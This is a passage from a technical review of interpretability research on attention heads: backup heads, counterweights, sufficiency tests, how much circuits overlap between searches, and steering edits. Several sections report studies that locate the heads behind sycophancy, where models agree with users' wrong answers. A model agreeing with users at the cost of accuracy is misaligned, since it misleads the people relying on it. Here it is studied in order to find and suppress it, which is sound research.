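where $w$ is the direction in the logits that produces the behaviour. While $q = 1$, the term with $a_b$ in it vanishes. Ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to $a_b$ is zero, exactly as for the irrelevant head, which doesn't appear in the formula at all. The two heads have the same activation, the same gradient and the same ablation effect, so any score that uses only these three quantities has to rate them equally. With the primaries removed, $q = 0$ and the logits become $z_{\text{base}}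 + a_b w$. Now ablating the backup destroys the behaviour and ablating the other head still does nothing.

The proof covers scores computed from one head at a time. Scores that compare heads with each other can do better, and real backups are rarely completely dormant (the ones in GPT-2 small contribute 0.57 before anything is removed). A score based on which heads are active together identified the documented backups nearly as well as co-ablation did, without removing the primaries.

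Gong and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score 0.5.

| Score | AUC for the eight backups |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers, with no subtraction | 0.758 |
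| Heads active together | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The result depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they moved the output. When they used those sets as the primaries, the AUC averaged 0.40. Holding the normalisation factors fixed raised the AUC for the real name movers to 0.983, so rescaling doesn't explain why the backups stand out.

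Another experiment tested whether the eight top-ranked heads produce the repair. Freezing them after removing the name movers eliminated 0.90 of the margin, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads and 0.57 for the documented backups. The ranking may therefore have found compensating heads that the published list lacks.

Gong and colleagues also tested completeness. They ran a reduced circuit alone, measured how much its margin fell when the name movers were also ablated, and compared this with the fall in the whole model. The gap between the two falls was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups and 0.24 after adding the top eight heads. With eight random heads added instead, the gap was 0.50. But adding the top eight heads by the simpler score, which omits the subtraction, reduced the gap further, to 0.18, even though freezing those heads had almost no effect. A small gap is therefore poor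 evidence that the added heads are the backups.

The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. In 12 further tests on four kinds of head, the co-ablation score agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also looked for missing induction heads in eight other models. Co-ablation did better than a random choice in all eight, and better than taking the next strongest induction heads in five.

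The method is fast enough to try on the haiku problem. It takes two forward evaluations per head, plus two shared ones. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

A greedy joint search can also give credit to heads that other heads mask, because after the first step it scores each remaining head with the chosen heads already ablated. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) used one in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* to find the heads that copy a domain name or IP address from a prompt. Their search first ablates the head whose removal does the most damage. It then keeps that head ablated and adds whichever head does the most further damage, repeating this until it has ten heads or a step adds less than 5% of the damage done by the first.

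In each of five models, the greedy search picked only three to five of the 20 heads that Kadir and colleagues had chosen by scoring heads separately, yet ablating either set did equal damage. The small overlap may partly reflect redundancy, but the two methods also used different criteria. The separate scores combined several tests, including whether a head mattered more for this task than for others, while the greedy search used only damage. The greedy search also chose from just the 30 heads that did the most damage when ablated alone. A fully dormant backup would never have entered that pool, so a greedy search for backups should consider every head.

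### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent repair mostly reflects opposition that existed before the ablation. On their account, other components were already working against the removed component, and their opposition fades with the signal that caused it, without anything switching on in response.

An ablation gives only one measurement of the damaged model, so it can't show whether a response is gradual or sudden. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. They asked four models whether factual statements were true or false, and paired each statement $x$ with a version $x'$ that has the opposite answer. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carry more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then set the core's activation $a_c$ to

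$$a_c(x) + \frac{1 - \lambda}{2}\,\big[a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big].$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the core has its normal value, at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value from the opposite statement, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between and favours neither answer. At each dose $\lambda$, they measured how much another unit $r$ was contributing to the original verdict. To do this they replaced the unit's activation with the value it would have on the opposite statement, in a model whose core had been shifted in the same way, and recorded how far the margin fell. Between −1 and 1 the contributions followed roughly a straight line,

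$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

A unit with a negative slope $\gamma_r$, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, contributes more to the original verdict as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive slope, which they call a relay, passes the core's signal on.

One neuron in Gemma-2-9B shows how a counterweight can be mistaken for a repairer. On true statements, its intercept is −0.33 and its slope is −0.73. It therefore contributes −1.06 in the normal model, which works against the correct verdict. It contributes −0.33 with the core at its neutral point and +0.40 with the core fully reversed. An experimenter who neutralised the core would record 0.73 of repair from this neuron, even though it would still be working against the correct verdict, but less strongly.

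Of the 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The proportion may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words like "true" and "false". The units were also smaller than heads. Each was a single neuron, or a single direction within a head or a feed-forward layer.

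The lines predicted contributions at doses that Ahmad and colleagues had held out, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Slightly curved fits did better, so the straight line is an approximation, but the experiment supports a gradual response. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked, much less than the figure from Rushing and Nanda, probably because swapping one natural value for another need not reduce the norm of the residual stream as deleting a head does.

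Ahmad and colleagues also suggest that deletion gives such noisy results because replacing a component with its average puts it at a different $\lambda$ for every prompt. This value can be extreme when the two versions of a prompt differ little. For one of the name movers in GPT-2 small, average ablation put $\lambda$ outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40% of prompt pairs.

They then applied the same procedure to whole heads in the indirect object circuit, using two of the name movers as the core. Of the ten later heads in the circuit, seven followed the line, all with negative slopes. Five of the seven were backups, one was the third name mover, and one was a negative name mover. The negative name mover had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. The slopes of the five backups add up to about −0.31.

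One of the three exceptions, the other negative name mover, had a curved response, which Ahmad and colleagues traced to its dependence on the first. When they fixed the first at its reversed value along with the core, the second's response became linear and its slope nearly quadrupled. Fixing one compensating head can therefore reveal the response of another.

### What each account predicts for steering

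The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A negative slope shows that a head contributes more as the name movers' signal falls. This would be equally true of a backup that starts at zero, so the slope doesn't establish Ahmad and colleagues' conclusion that the backups in GPT-2 small were already opposing the name movers. Gong and colleagues measured a positive direct contribution from the backups in the intact model, so the backups as a group seem to have been helping slightly. The negative name mover with the steep slope is a clearer case of a head that was already opposing the name movers.

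The methods also tend to find different components. Co-ablation rewards heads whose effect grows when the primaries are gone. A counterweight's effect usually shrinks at first, as in the Gemma example, so it gets a negative score. GPT-2 small probably contains both kinds of head, and they would respond differently to steering:

| | Backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in the intact model | Little or none | Against the behaviour |
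| Result of removing it alone | Little change | The behaviour gets stronger |
| Response to weakening the primary signal | Starts to supply the behaviour | Opposes less, and may end up helping |
| Expected response to strengthening it | None | Opposes more |

In the two-head example, editing the backup was the efficient way to suppress the behaviour, while a stronger push was enough to overcome a counterweight. The haiku researcher is more likely to know about her model's counterweights than about its backups, because counterweights have an effect in the intact model. Wang and colleagues, for example, found the negative name movers by patching single heads. These heads would appear in a ranking by absolute score but not in one that kept only positive scores.

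Adding $\alpha$ times the difference between two prompts sets a head's dose to $\lambda = 1 - 2\alpha$, so a steering strength of $\alpha = 1$ corresponds to full reversal. For the steepest negative name mover, changing $\lambda$ from 1 to −1 moves its contribution by about 1.8 towards the original name. This is substantial resistance to steering, but the head was already in the published circuit.

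Beyond full reversal, the responses level off, so the straight line predicts more compensation than Ahmad and colleagues observed. This suggests that counterweights offset a smaller share of a strong push than of a weak one. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used strengths from 1 to 10, which correspond to $\lambda$ between −1 and −19, so the slopes give little information about how much compensation their edits triggered.

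### Other tasks

Some behaviours seem to have no backup circuit. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models choose between a living and a non-living continuation. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm". They used attribution patching to find circuits that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. They then deleted each circuit and repeated the search on what remained.

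The best circuit they could find in the remainder restored less than 0.05% of the difference. When they deleted only the 20 most important connections, the best remaining circuit restored between 1.6% and 5.6%. GPT-2 small, by contrast, kept 89% of its margin on the Mary-and-John task after losing all three name movers.

Punzo and colleagues note that their search could have missed a backup spread over many weak connections. Their deletions could also have disabled a backup, because a backup usually needs the same inputs as the head it replaces. The backup name movers, for example, still depend on earlier parts of the circuit to identify the repeated name. One of the highest-scoring connections in the animacy circuits runs from the input to the first feed-forward block, and cutting it would probably disable any later backup. Removing only the last few components would be a fairer test. The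 most important components in these circuits are also mostly feed-forward blocks, and attention heads contribute much less, so the result is weak evidence about attention heads.

Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, is closer to the haiku problem. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, used system prompts to make Gemma-2-9B-it agree out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They ablated 96 heads one at a time and found 26 that mattered more for warm agreement than for the other two kinds. Then they ablated some of these heads together. They measured the damage by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved.

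Ablating one pair of heads in layer 22 together caused 1.74 times the sum of the damage from ablating each separately, which Jain and colleagues call synergy. For another pair in the same layer, the ratio was 0.24, which they call redundancy. The ratio was only 0.18 for the six most important heads, but close to 1 for the top ten.

These labels are the reverse of what we would expect from redundancy. If two heads can replace each other, removing either one does little damage, so removing both should do more than the sum of the separate removals. Gong and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small, where removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times the damage of removing each one separately. If both heads are necessary, the joint damage should be less than the sum, because the first removal leaves little for the second to destroy. On this reading, the "synergistic" pair are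 the better candidates for backups.

But the measurements may not show any interaction. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the shift in the logits. If two independent heads shift the logits equally in the same direction, removing both doubles the shift and quadruples the divergence, which is twice the sum of the separate values. If they shift the logits in opposite directions, the joint divergence can be close to zero. Independent heads could therefore produce both the 1.74 and 0.24 ratios. Heads in the same layer also don't receive each other's outputs, so removing one head in these pairs can't change what the other does. The freezing experiments on the name movers are better evidence because they show the backups' response directly and what happens without it.

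The top ten heads together accounted for 4.4% of the effect of removing layer 22's whole output. For this behaviour, the main obstacle to editing a few heads may be that most of the relevant computation happens elsewhere, whether or not other components compensate for the edit.

### From removal to steering

Jain and colleagues also compared removing a signal with adding one. For each kind of sycophancy, they found eight directions in the residual stream that captured how the agreeable model's activations differed from the neutral model's. Adding the average difference along these directions to the neutral model reproduced 98% of the shift in behaviour for the approval-seeking kind, 86% for the warm kind and 40% for the conflict-avoiding kind. Removing such directions from an already sycophantic model had less than 7% of the effect on its output that removing the whole layer's output had.

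A removal experiment would have suggested that these directions hardly matter, although for two of the three kinds they were nearly enough to produce the behaviour. Danilov and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry in sparse autoencoder features. If it also holds for heads, backup heads that compensate for an ablation won't necessarily counteract a steering vector, and the number of heads that must be ablated to stop a behaviour is a poor guide to how many must be steered to produce it.

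The dose experiments come closest to steering, since they replace the original signal with its opposite and measure how later components respond. But Ahmad and colleagues never raised $\lambda$ above 1, so they didn't test edits that strengthen an existing signal, where backups and counterweights should differ most. They also pushed only one or two components at a time and measured the result on a single token, whereas a researcher steering a haiku review pushes many heads over hundreds of tokens.

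## Sufficiency experiments: how few heads are enough, and whether the set is unique

A researcher can also test heads by disabling every attention head in the model, restoring a chosen few, and checking whether the behaviour returns. If restoring two heads is enough, those two look like a complete list of targets for steering, and the case for steering more heads looks weak.

But passing this test doesn't show that the heads are necessary or that the set is unique. In the invented two-head model, either head alone gives at least 90% of the normal total, so each head is a sufficient set by itself and neither is necessary.

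Disabling everything else also disables any heads that counteract the behaviour. A head that produces the behaviour on its own may therefore fail to produce it in the intact model, where a steering edit has to work. Activation patching leaves the rest of the model running, so a patching test of sufficiency is closer to steering.

### Sycophancy from one or two heads

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) searched twelve models for heads that two tasks share. In the sycophancy task, a user states an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the other task, which Pandey calls factual lying, the model judges whether a statement is true. For each task, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their average output differed between correct and incorrect answers, and kept the heads near the top of both rankings. This gave 13 of the 208 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 16 of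 the 1,600 in Phi-4.

Pandey then disabled all the heads in several models and restored the shared ones in order of rank, using 100 prompts at each step:

| Model | Agreement with wrong answers, intact model | Highest agreement with only restored heads | Heads needed to reach 80% of the intact rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32% | 58% | 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10% | 79% | 1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 9% | 10% | 8 |
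| Phi-4 | 1% | 41% | 1 |

Phi-4's low starting rate makes its target very easy to reach, so the last column makes it look more concentrated than Gemma-2-2B. Phi-4 only has to agree with one wrong answer in 100, while Gemma-2-2B has to agree with 26. Ratios are also misleading when starting rates differ this much. Phi-4's rate rose 41-fold and Gemma-2-2B's only 1.8-fold, although the increases were 40 and 26 percentage points. Pandey therefore recommends comparing the percentage points.

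The 40-point increase combines the effect of restoring one head with the effect of disabling the other 1,599, because Phi-4's 1% is the rate in the intact model. The reduced model also does poorly on faithfulness, since it agrees 41% of the time and the intact model agrees 1% of the time. Still, the result suggests that something in the intact Phi-4 normally suppresses this head's effect.

In Mistral-7B, restoring the heads never produced agreement, but it moved the logit difference from −1.43 to −0.87, about 39% of the way to the point where agreement becomes the more likely answer. A rate that counts only final answers does not measure this change, so the number of heads that looks sufficient depends partly on how close the disabled model is to changing its answer.

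When Pandey zeroed all 13 shared heads in the otherwise intact Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging plain statements barely changed (69% to 70%). Pandey concludes that the heads carry a signal that the user is wrong, and that the model agrees with the user more readily without it. This fits the removal result but is harder to reconcile with the restoration result, where the top two heads from the same set increased agreement. Both results could be right, because the experiments involved different numbers of heads and left the rest of the model in very different states.

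A sufficiency test doesn't show which direction to steer. Zeroing the shared heads lowered sycophancy by 61 points in Qwen3-8B but made Gemma-2-2B much more sycophantic.

Pandey also tested two Llama models with 70 billion parameters by copying in the shared heads' activations from prompts where the user was right. This recovered about 13% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt, while random heads recovered almost nothing or caused a slight loss. Replacing the shared heads' activations with their averages didn't weaken the behaviour, which Pandey attributes to redundancy in large models. That may be the reason, but because these heads account for only 13% of the difference, removing them might matter little even if nothing compensated. In one of the two models, Llama-3.3-70B, the removal also moved the output by 20% in the opposite direction, which we wouldn't expect from redundancy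 alone.

### Heads that carry the user's opinion

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out that Pandey compared correct opinions with incorrect ones, so the shared heads probably track truth more than the user's opinion. Their own study compared prompts with and without an opinion, using multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly when asked plainly but got wrong when the user named a wrong option.

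To separate heads that carry the opinion from heads that fetch the answer, they also used a third prompt with no opinion, in which the correct answer had a different letter. Heads in the later layers mattered both when an opinion changed the model's answer and when the relabelling did, while a group of earlier heads mattered only when there was an opinion.

In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the outputs of four of these early heads from the plain prompt into the opinion prompt reduced sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%. It starts at 100% because the test includes only questions on which the opinion had produced a sycophantic answer. The signal was more spread out in the other two models. Copying ten heads reduced sycophancy to 18.6% in Mistral-7B and 23.0% in Gemma-2-9B, and copying twenty reduced it to 13.1% in Gemma-2-9B.

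This is better evidence for narrow steering than the restoration experiments, because Llama's other 1,020 heads were running normally and could have compensated, but mostly didn't. One likely reason is that the edited heads come early. Later heads that read the user's opinion from the residual stream, including any backups for the heads that fetch the answer, then receive less of it. Editing a signal near its source may therefore take fewer heads than editing it near the output, where backups still receive their inputs.

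For their removal tests, Chen, Ying and colleagues ablated each head separately and ranked the heads by the sum of two accuracies, one on prompts with a misleading opinion and one on plain prompts. They didn't reuse the ranking from patching because patching changes only the part of a head's output that depends on the opinion, whereas ablation removes the whole output. Ablating a head with a high patching score may therefore hurt accuracy for reasons unrelated to the opinion.

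| Model | Largest gain in accuracy with a misleading opinion | Largest loss of accuracy on plain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

These figures are for removing one head at a time, and the head with the largest gain isn't necessarily the one with the largest loss. A loss of 5 or 6 points is small compared with the gain in Llama, but about a third of the best gain in the other two models. If several heads must be removed, the losses could add up.

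Adding a steering vector to a head resembles patching more than ablation in that it leaves the rest of the head's output in place. But a fixed vector also changes the head's output on prompts where nobody has expressed an opinion, and patching scores don't measure the resulting harm. Testing the actual edit on prompts with and without an expressed opinion would give the safest ranking of heads.

Eight of the top ten heads stayed in the top ten for open-ended trivia questions, for opinions stated in a second turn, and for opinions that described an answer without naming it. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four stayed, and some of the newly important heads seemed to suppress the model's original answer. Like "Are you sure?", "I love this haiku" doesn't name an answer, so the haiku researcher would have to repeat the search on her own prompts.

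### A behaviour that needs many heads

Some behaviours need more than a handful of heads. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models learn arbitrary labels from examples in a prompt. The model sees sentences labelled "foo" or "bar" and has to label a new one. The labels might mark complaints and compliments, for example. Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label.

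In Qwen3-4B, about ninety heads in the upper layers, called readers, attend from the end of the prompt to the labels of similar sentences and copy those labels. About two dozen other heads, called brakes, push the output away from whichever label came last. Without the brakes, the model is biased towards the most recent label.

Gao and Gao kept the heads they had identified and replaced the outputs of all the others. They report that 79 heads preserved about 60% of the margin. When the replacement values came from similar prompts, their figures work out to 59% for rare labels such as "zorp" and 49% for labels such as "foo". A random set of about the same size preserved less than 15%.

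They then added 110 heads that mattered when the labels were meaningful words, which brought the set to 189 of the model's 1,152 heads. On its own, this set had a margin of about 1.4 for the "foo" labels and 2.4 for the rare ones, compared with 0.55 and 1.14 in the intact model. It overshoots because many of the heads left out were working against the answer, which may also be why the restored heads in Gemma-2-2B overshot.

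These counts depend on how the test was designed. Gao and Gao replaced heads only at the last position in the prompt, so the earlier steps, in which the model stores each label with its sentence's class, still had all their heads. The whole behaviour may therefore need more than 189 heads. The replacement values also mattered. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, the margin turned negative whichever heads they kept, and the identified set did no better than a random one. The test distinguished good sets from bad ones only when the averages came from matching prompts.

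Gao and Gao don't offer a minimal set. Removing the most important reader lowered the margin by only 0.09, compared with 0.74 for removing twenty. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether each head becomes necessary once others are gone, which minimality requires. A much smaller set could be sufficient, so 189 isn't a lower bound on the number of heads needed.

They explain the large number of heads by the weak output of each one, not by backups. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. In logic-gate terms, this dependence is additive.

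If weak output were the whole explanation, amplifying a few heads should do as well as using many. Gao and Gao tested this on three readers:

| Change to the model | Rare labels | "Foo"-type labels |
|---|---|---|
| Double the three readers | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| Multiply them by eight | −0.56 | −0.84 |
| Remove seventeen other readers | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Remove the seventeen and multiply the three by four | −0.46 | −0.44 |

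After the removal, amplifying the three readers recovered about half of the lost margin for rare labels and about an eighth for the other labels. Gao and Gao conclude that the missing readers carried information that these three lack.

The first row matters more for steering, because a researcher normally has the whole model to work with. Doubling three readers out of ninety strengthened the behaviour considerably, whereas doubling three random heads raised the margin by only about 0.04. So a behaviour may need many heads to work at all and still respond when only a few are edited. In the second row, however, a large enough push damaged the behaviour it was meant to strengthen, so this approach has a limit.

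### Different circuits that do the same task

Each set described so far came from one search. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested whether a second search would find the same circuit. They also used GPT-2 and the Mary-and-John task, and searched the roughly 32,500 connections between the model's components. Their method learns which connections to keep and sets the rest to zero. It favours selections that do the task, use few connections, and leave the remaining connections unable to do the task. On later runs, they added a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier circuit.

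Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both produced the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections that appeared in either. That is about twice the overlap expected by chance, since two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. Over twenty runs, the circuits averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all twenty circuits.

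Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that the different circuits are all active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads. If so, after a steering edit to one circuit, the others could still produce the original behaviour.

Their own results give a reason to doubt this. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing. The remaining model still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections, yet it couldn't do the task. Either the second circuit needs the 96 connections it shares with the first, or it works only when the surrounding connections are off. Either way, unlike the backup name movers, the second circuit doesn't take over when the first is removed.

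Chen, Jin and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, different small sets of connections will add up to almost the same output because there are so many possible sets. Finding many sufficient circuits therefore doesn't show that the model has learned many separate ways of doing the task.

Their smallest circuit shows how misleading sufficiency can be. It has three connections, running from the input through the first feed-forward block to one head in layer 10 and then to the output, and it picks the right name 86.7% of the time. But that head is one of the two negative name movers, which make the correct name less likely in the intact model.

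The circuit probably succeeds by counting names. With no input to its queries and keys, the head should attend equally to every token and suppress each name in proportion to how often it appears. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head suppresses "John" more and "Mary" scores higher. Steering the intact model by amplifying this head would probably make the correct answer less likely.

Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The three connections form a single chain, which one removal is enough to break, so they are not backups for one another. The second removal must lower accuracy by disrupting other routes that use the same connections. Accuracy of 31% is worse than guessing, so the model tended to choose the wrong name after two removals.

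Other search methods also gave varying results. The result of the search that discards connections one by one again depended on order, this time that of the heads within a layer. Attribution patching selected different connections when Chen, Jin and colleagues changed only the names in the prompts.

All of these comparisons count shared connections, but a target list for steering contains heads. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, so two circuits with over a thousand connections each could use many of the same heads and connect them differently. The low overlap therefore doesn't establish that there are two separate lists of heads to steer. However, a steering experiment on a Pythia model, described in the next section, found two sets with no heads in common. The low overlap does show that a list from one search shouldn't be treated as the only possible one. If editing the heads on the first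 list fails, another list of the same length may be worth trying before a longer one.

### Different circuits that are one mechanism

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared both the function and the components of circuits. They gave five Pythia models, a family of open models for research, a simple copying task. Each prompt contained five words followed by a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and the model had to produce the target. They grouped the words by their frequency in the training data. For each model, they ran circuit discovery three times on each of four frequency groups and a mixed group, which gave 75 circuits.

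In the largest model, two circuits from different groups shared on average 37% of their combined connections. Two circuits from the same group shared only 39%, so most of the variation came from the search itself and very little from the words.

Functional tests, however, gave little sign that the connections found for only one group were specialised. Adding them to the shared connections helped the other groups 81% to 97% as much as their own. The connections that appeared for most groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between prompts from different groups and found that the model could use them interchangeably.

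To check that their methods could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The circuits in these models did differ in function. The tests on the Pythia models could still have missed small differences, or differences at particular token positions, which they didn't examine.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen, Jin and colleagues penalised overlap and then looked for connections that appeared in all twenty circuits, which is a demanding standard. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections found for all five groups, they recovered just 14% to 71% of the accuracy, far less than with the connections found for most groups. And the 11 connections common to all twenty GPT-2 circuits were enough alone to get the right name over 90% of the time. Both studies found a reusable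 core, and both found that discovery adds many other connections that vary from run to run.

For steering, this favours repeating the search and keeping the heads that appear in most runs. Combining the results of every run would give a much broader list, but on the copying task the extra connections added almost nothing. However, a list based on easy or uniform prompts may leave out heads that harder prompts need. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on common words reached only 72% accuracy on rarer words, while the larger circuits found on rarer words reached 92% on common ones.

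Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that, when testing a circuit, keeping every outgoing connection from each chosen component instead of only the selected connections raised measured accuracy by up to 85 points. They regard the higher figure as inflated, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain the model. But a steering edit to a head's output also affects all of its outgoing connections, so the test that keeps them all is more relevant for choosing heads to steer.

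The measured overlap between two lists of heads can depend on how ties are broken. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small transformers to predict steps in logical proofs, and compared an ordinary model with one that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The lists of the top ten heads in the two models overlapped by 0.666, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. But many heads had tied scores, and the software broke the ties in numerical order of the heads, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

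These were two separately trained models, so the result isn't evidence about redundancy within one model. But the haiku researcher, choosing ten heads out of 1,024, could easily make the same mistake when she compares two searches. Sheng and Fu recommend reporting how a study breaks ties, where it sets its cutoff, and how much overlap random selection would give. If many heads are tied at her cutoff, the choice among them is arbitrary, and she could test several versions of her list before concluding that ten heads are too few.

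## Steering tests that compare circuit heads with other choices

Listing ten heads amounts to predicting that editing them will change the behaviour. Researchers have tested such predictions by steering the listed heads and then steering others. Most of these tests compare lists of the same length, so they show which way of ranking heads is better, but not whether steering needs more heads than a circuit contains. Testing that would require comparing the circuit with a larger set that includes it.

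### Editing facts where the model doesn't seem to store them

Research on facts first raised doubts about using localisation to choose where to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original outputs of a few neighbouring feed-forward layers. The tracing effect for those layers is the share of the lost probability that returns.

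Hase and colleagues then edited the same facts with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix in one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how far the false answer's probability rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. The size of a layer's tracing effect did little to predict how well editing that layer worked. The tracing effect explained 1.6% of the variation in success, while the choice of layer explained 94.7%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

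The edits worked at almost every layer, which makes these percentages easy to misread. ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Tracing therefore had little variation to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure at the last layer. The experiment shows that there are many good places to edit, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact, but it doesn't show that tracing points to bad ones.

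Mueller suggested that redundancy might explain the mismatch. Editing one layer of GPT-J was nearly always enough to replace the original answers, so any duplicates of these facts in the model didn't prevent the change.

Hase and colleagues also made the edit more like the tracing by keeping the noise on the subject and training the edit to restore the true answer. Tracing effects then helped predict success, but always choosing an early or middle layer still worked better. All of these edits permanently changed feed-forward weights, one layer at a time, so they are indirect evidence about steering attention heads. The experiments also didn't compare narrow edits with wide ones.

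### Trained edits at random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran a similar check on attention heads. They repeated the truthfulness experiment that introduced inference-time intervention (ITI), using Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads. ITI trains a probe, a simple classifier, on each head's output to tell truthful answers from false ones. It then steers the 16 heads with the most accurate probes by adding a scaled difference in means to each head's output.

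With these ordinary vectors, the choice of heads mattered a lot. Wang and Veitch compared the 16 selected heads with 16 random sets of the same size, using a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness. The selected heads did much better, and the random sets often had no noticeable effect.

But a head with an inaccurate probe also tends to have a noisy difference in means. The random heads may therefore have failed because of their vectors and not because of their location. To separate these explanations, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads $S$. In each layer, the trained edit adds

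$$(r \cdot a)\sum_{h \in S} W_O^{h}\, b^{h}$$

to the residual stream. Here $a$ lists the outputs of all the heads in the layer. Training sets $r$ and the vectors $b^h$ so that the model comes to favour the truthful answer in each of several thousand pairs. The edit still writes through the chosen heads, as ordinary steering does, but its strength $r \cdot a$ changes with the input.

After this training, 16 random heads often did as well as the 16 selected ones, and the selected ones did about as well as an edit trained across every head. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the edit across all heads, and none of the five had a highly accurate probe.

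A possible explanation is that later components read only the sum of what the heads write to the residual stream, so they can't distinguish one head's contribution from another's. Training can therefore steer the model through almost any head, by finding a vector that the head can write and that later layers respond to in the right way. What the head does in the unedited model may not matter much.

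The single-head edits were not fully local, because each acted through one head but its strength depended on the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer. For 19 of the 24 heads, editing that head alone did not match editing all heads, so the choice of head still matters when editing only one.

This test compares heads ranked by a probe with heads chosen at random, and neither set is a circuit. Even so, the single-head result counts against the argument from redundancy. If other heads reliably restored the original behaviour, an edit through just one of 1,024 heads shouldn't have been enough to change it.

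In the original ITI experiment, steering every head made answers no more truthful than steering 16. The trained edit across every head did far better than ITI, so poor vectors may have limited the earlier wide edit. If widening an ordinary steering edit doesn't help, the extra heads could still be useful.

### A worked example: closing parentheses

*Failure by Interference* compares a circuit ranking with another ranking and also runs a small test of adding circuit heads to a working edit. The models must finish a line of Python such as `print(str(str(454` with the right number of closing parentheses. All seven models, which have between 124 million and 7 billion parameters, represent one, two, three or four closing parentheses as a single token, so the task is a choice among four tokens. Every model could reliably close one or two parentheses, but accuracy on four ranged from 0% to 87%.

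The researchers found heads that favoured the right token even when the model chose the wrong one. One head in CodeLlama-7b picked the right token almost every time on all four versions of the task, while the whole model averaged 96%. They concluded that less reliable components were outvoting heads like this, and they developed a method called RASTEER to amplify the reliable ones. It ranks heads by what each one writes directly to the output:

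1. Multiply the head's output at the last token by the unembedding matrix, which gives the score that the head alone assigns to each token. Count the head as correct if the right closing token scores at least as high as the other three.
2. Count the versions of the task on which the head is correct at least 70% of the time. Heads that succeed on more versions rank higher.
3. Sort the heads within each group by F1, a measure that combines recall (how often the head promotes the right token) with precision (how often a token it promotes is right). A head promotes a token if it gives that token at least half of its highest score.

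Suppose that a head gives the four tokens scores of 3, 5, 8 and 6, in order, that no other token scores above 8, and that the right answer is three parentheses. The head counts as correct, but its precision is lower because it also promotes the tokens for two and four parentheses, which both score at least 4. Most of the useful heads likewise promoted wrong tokens along with the right one.

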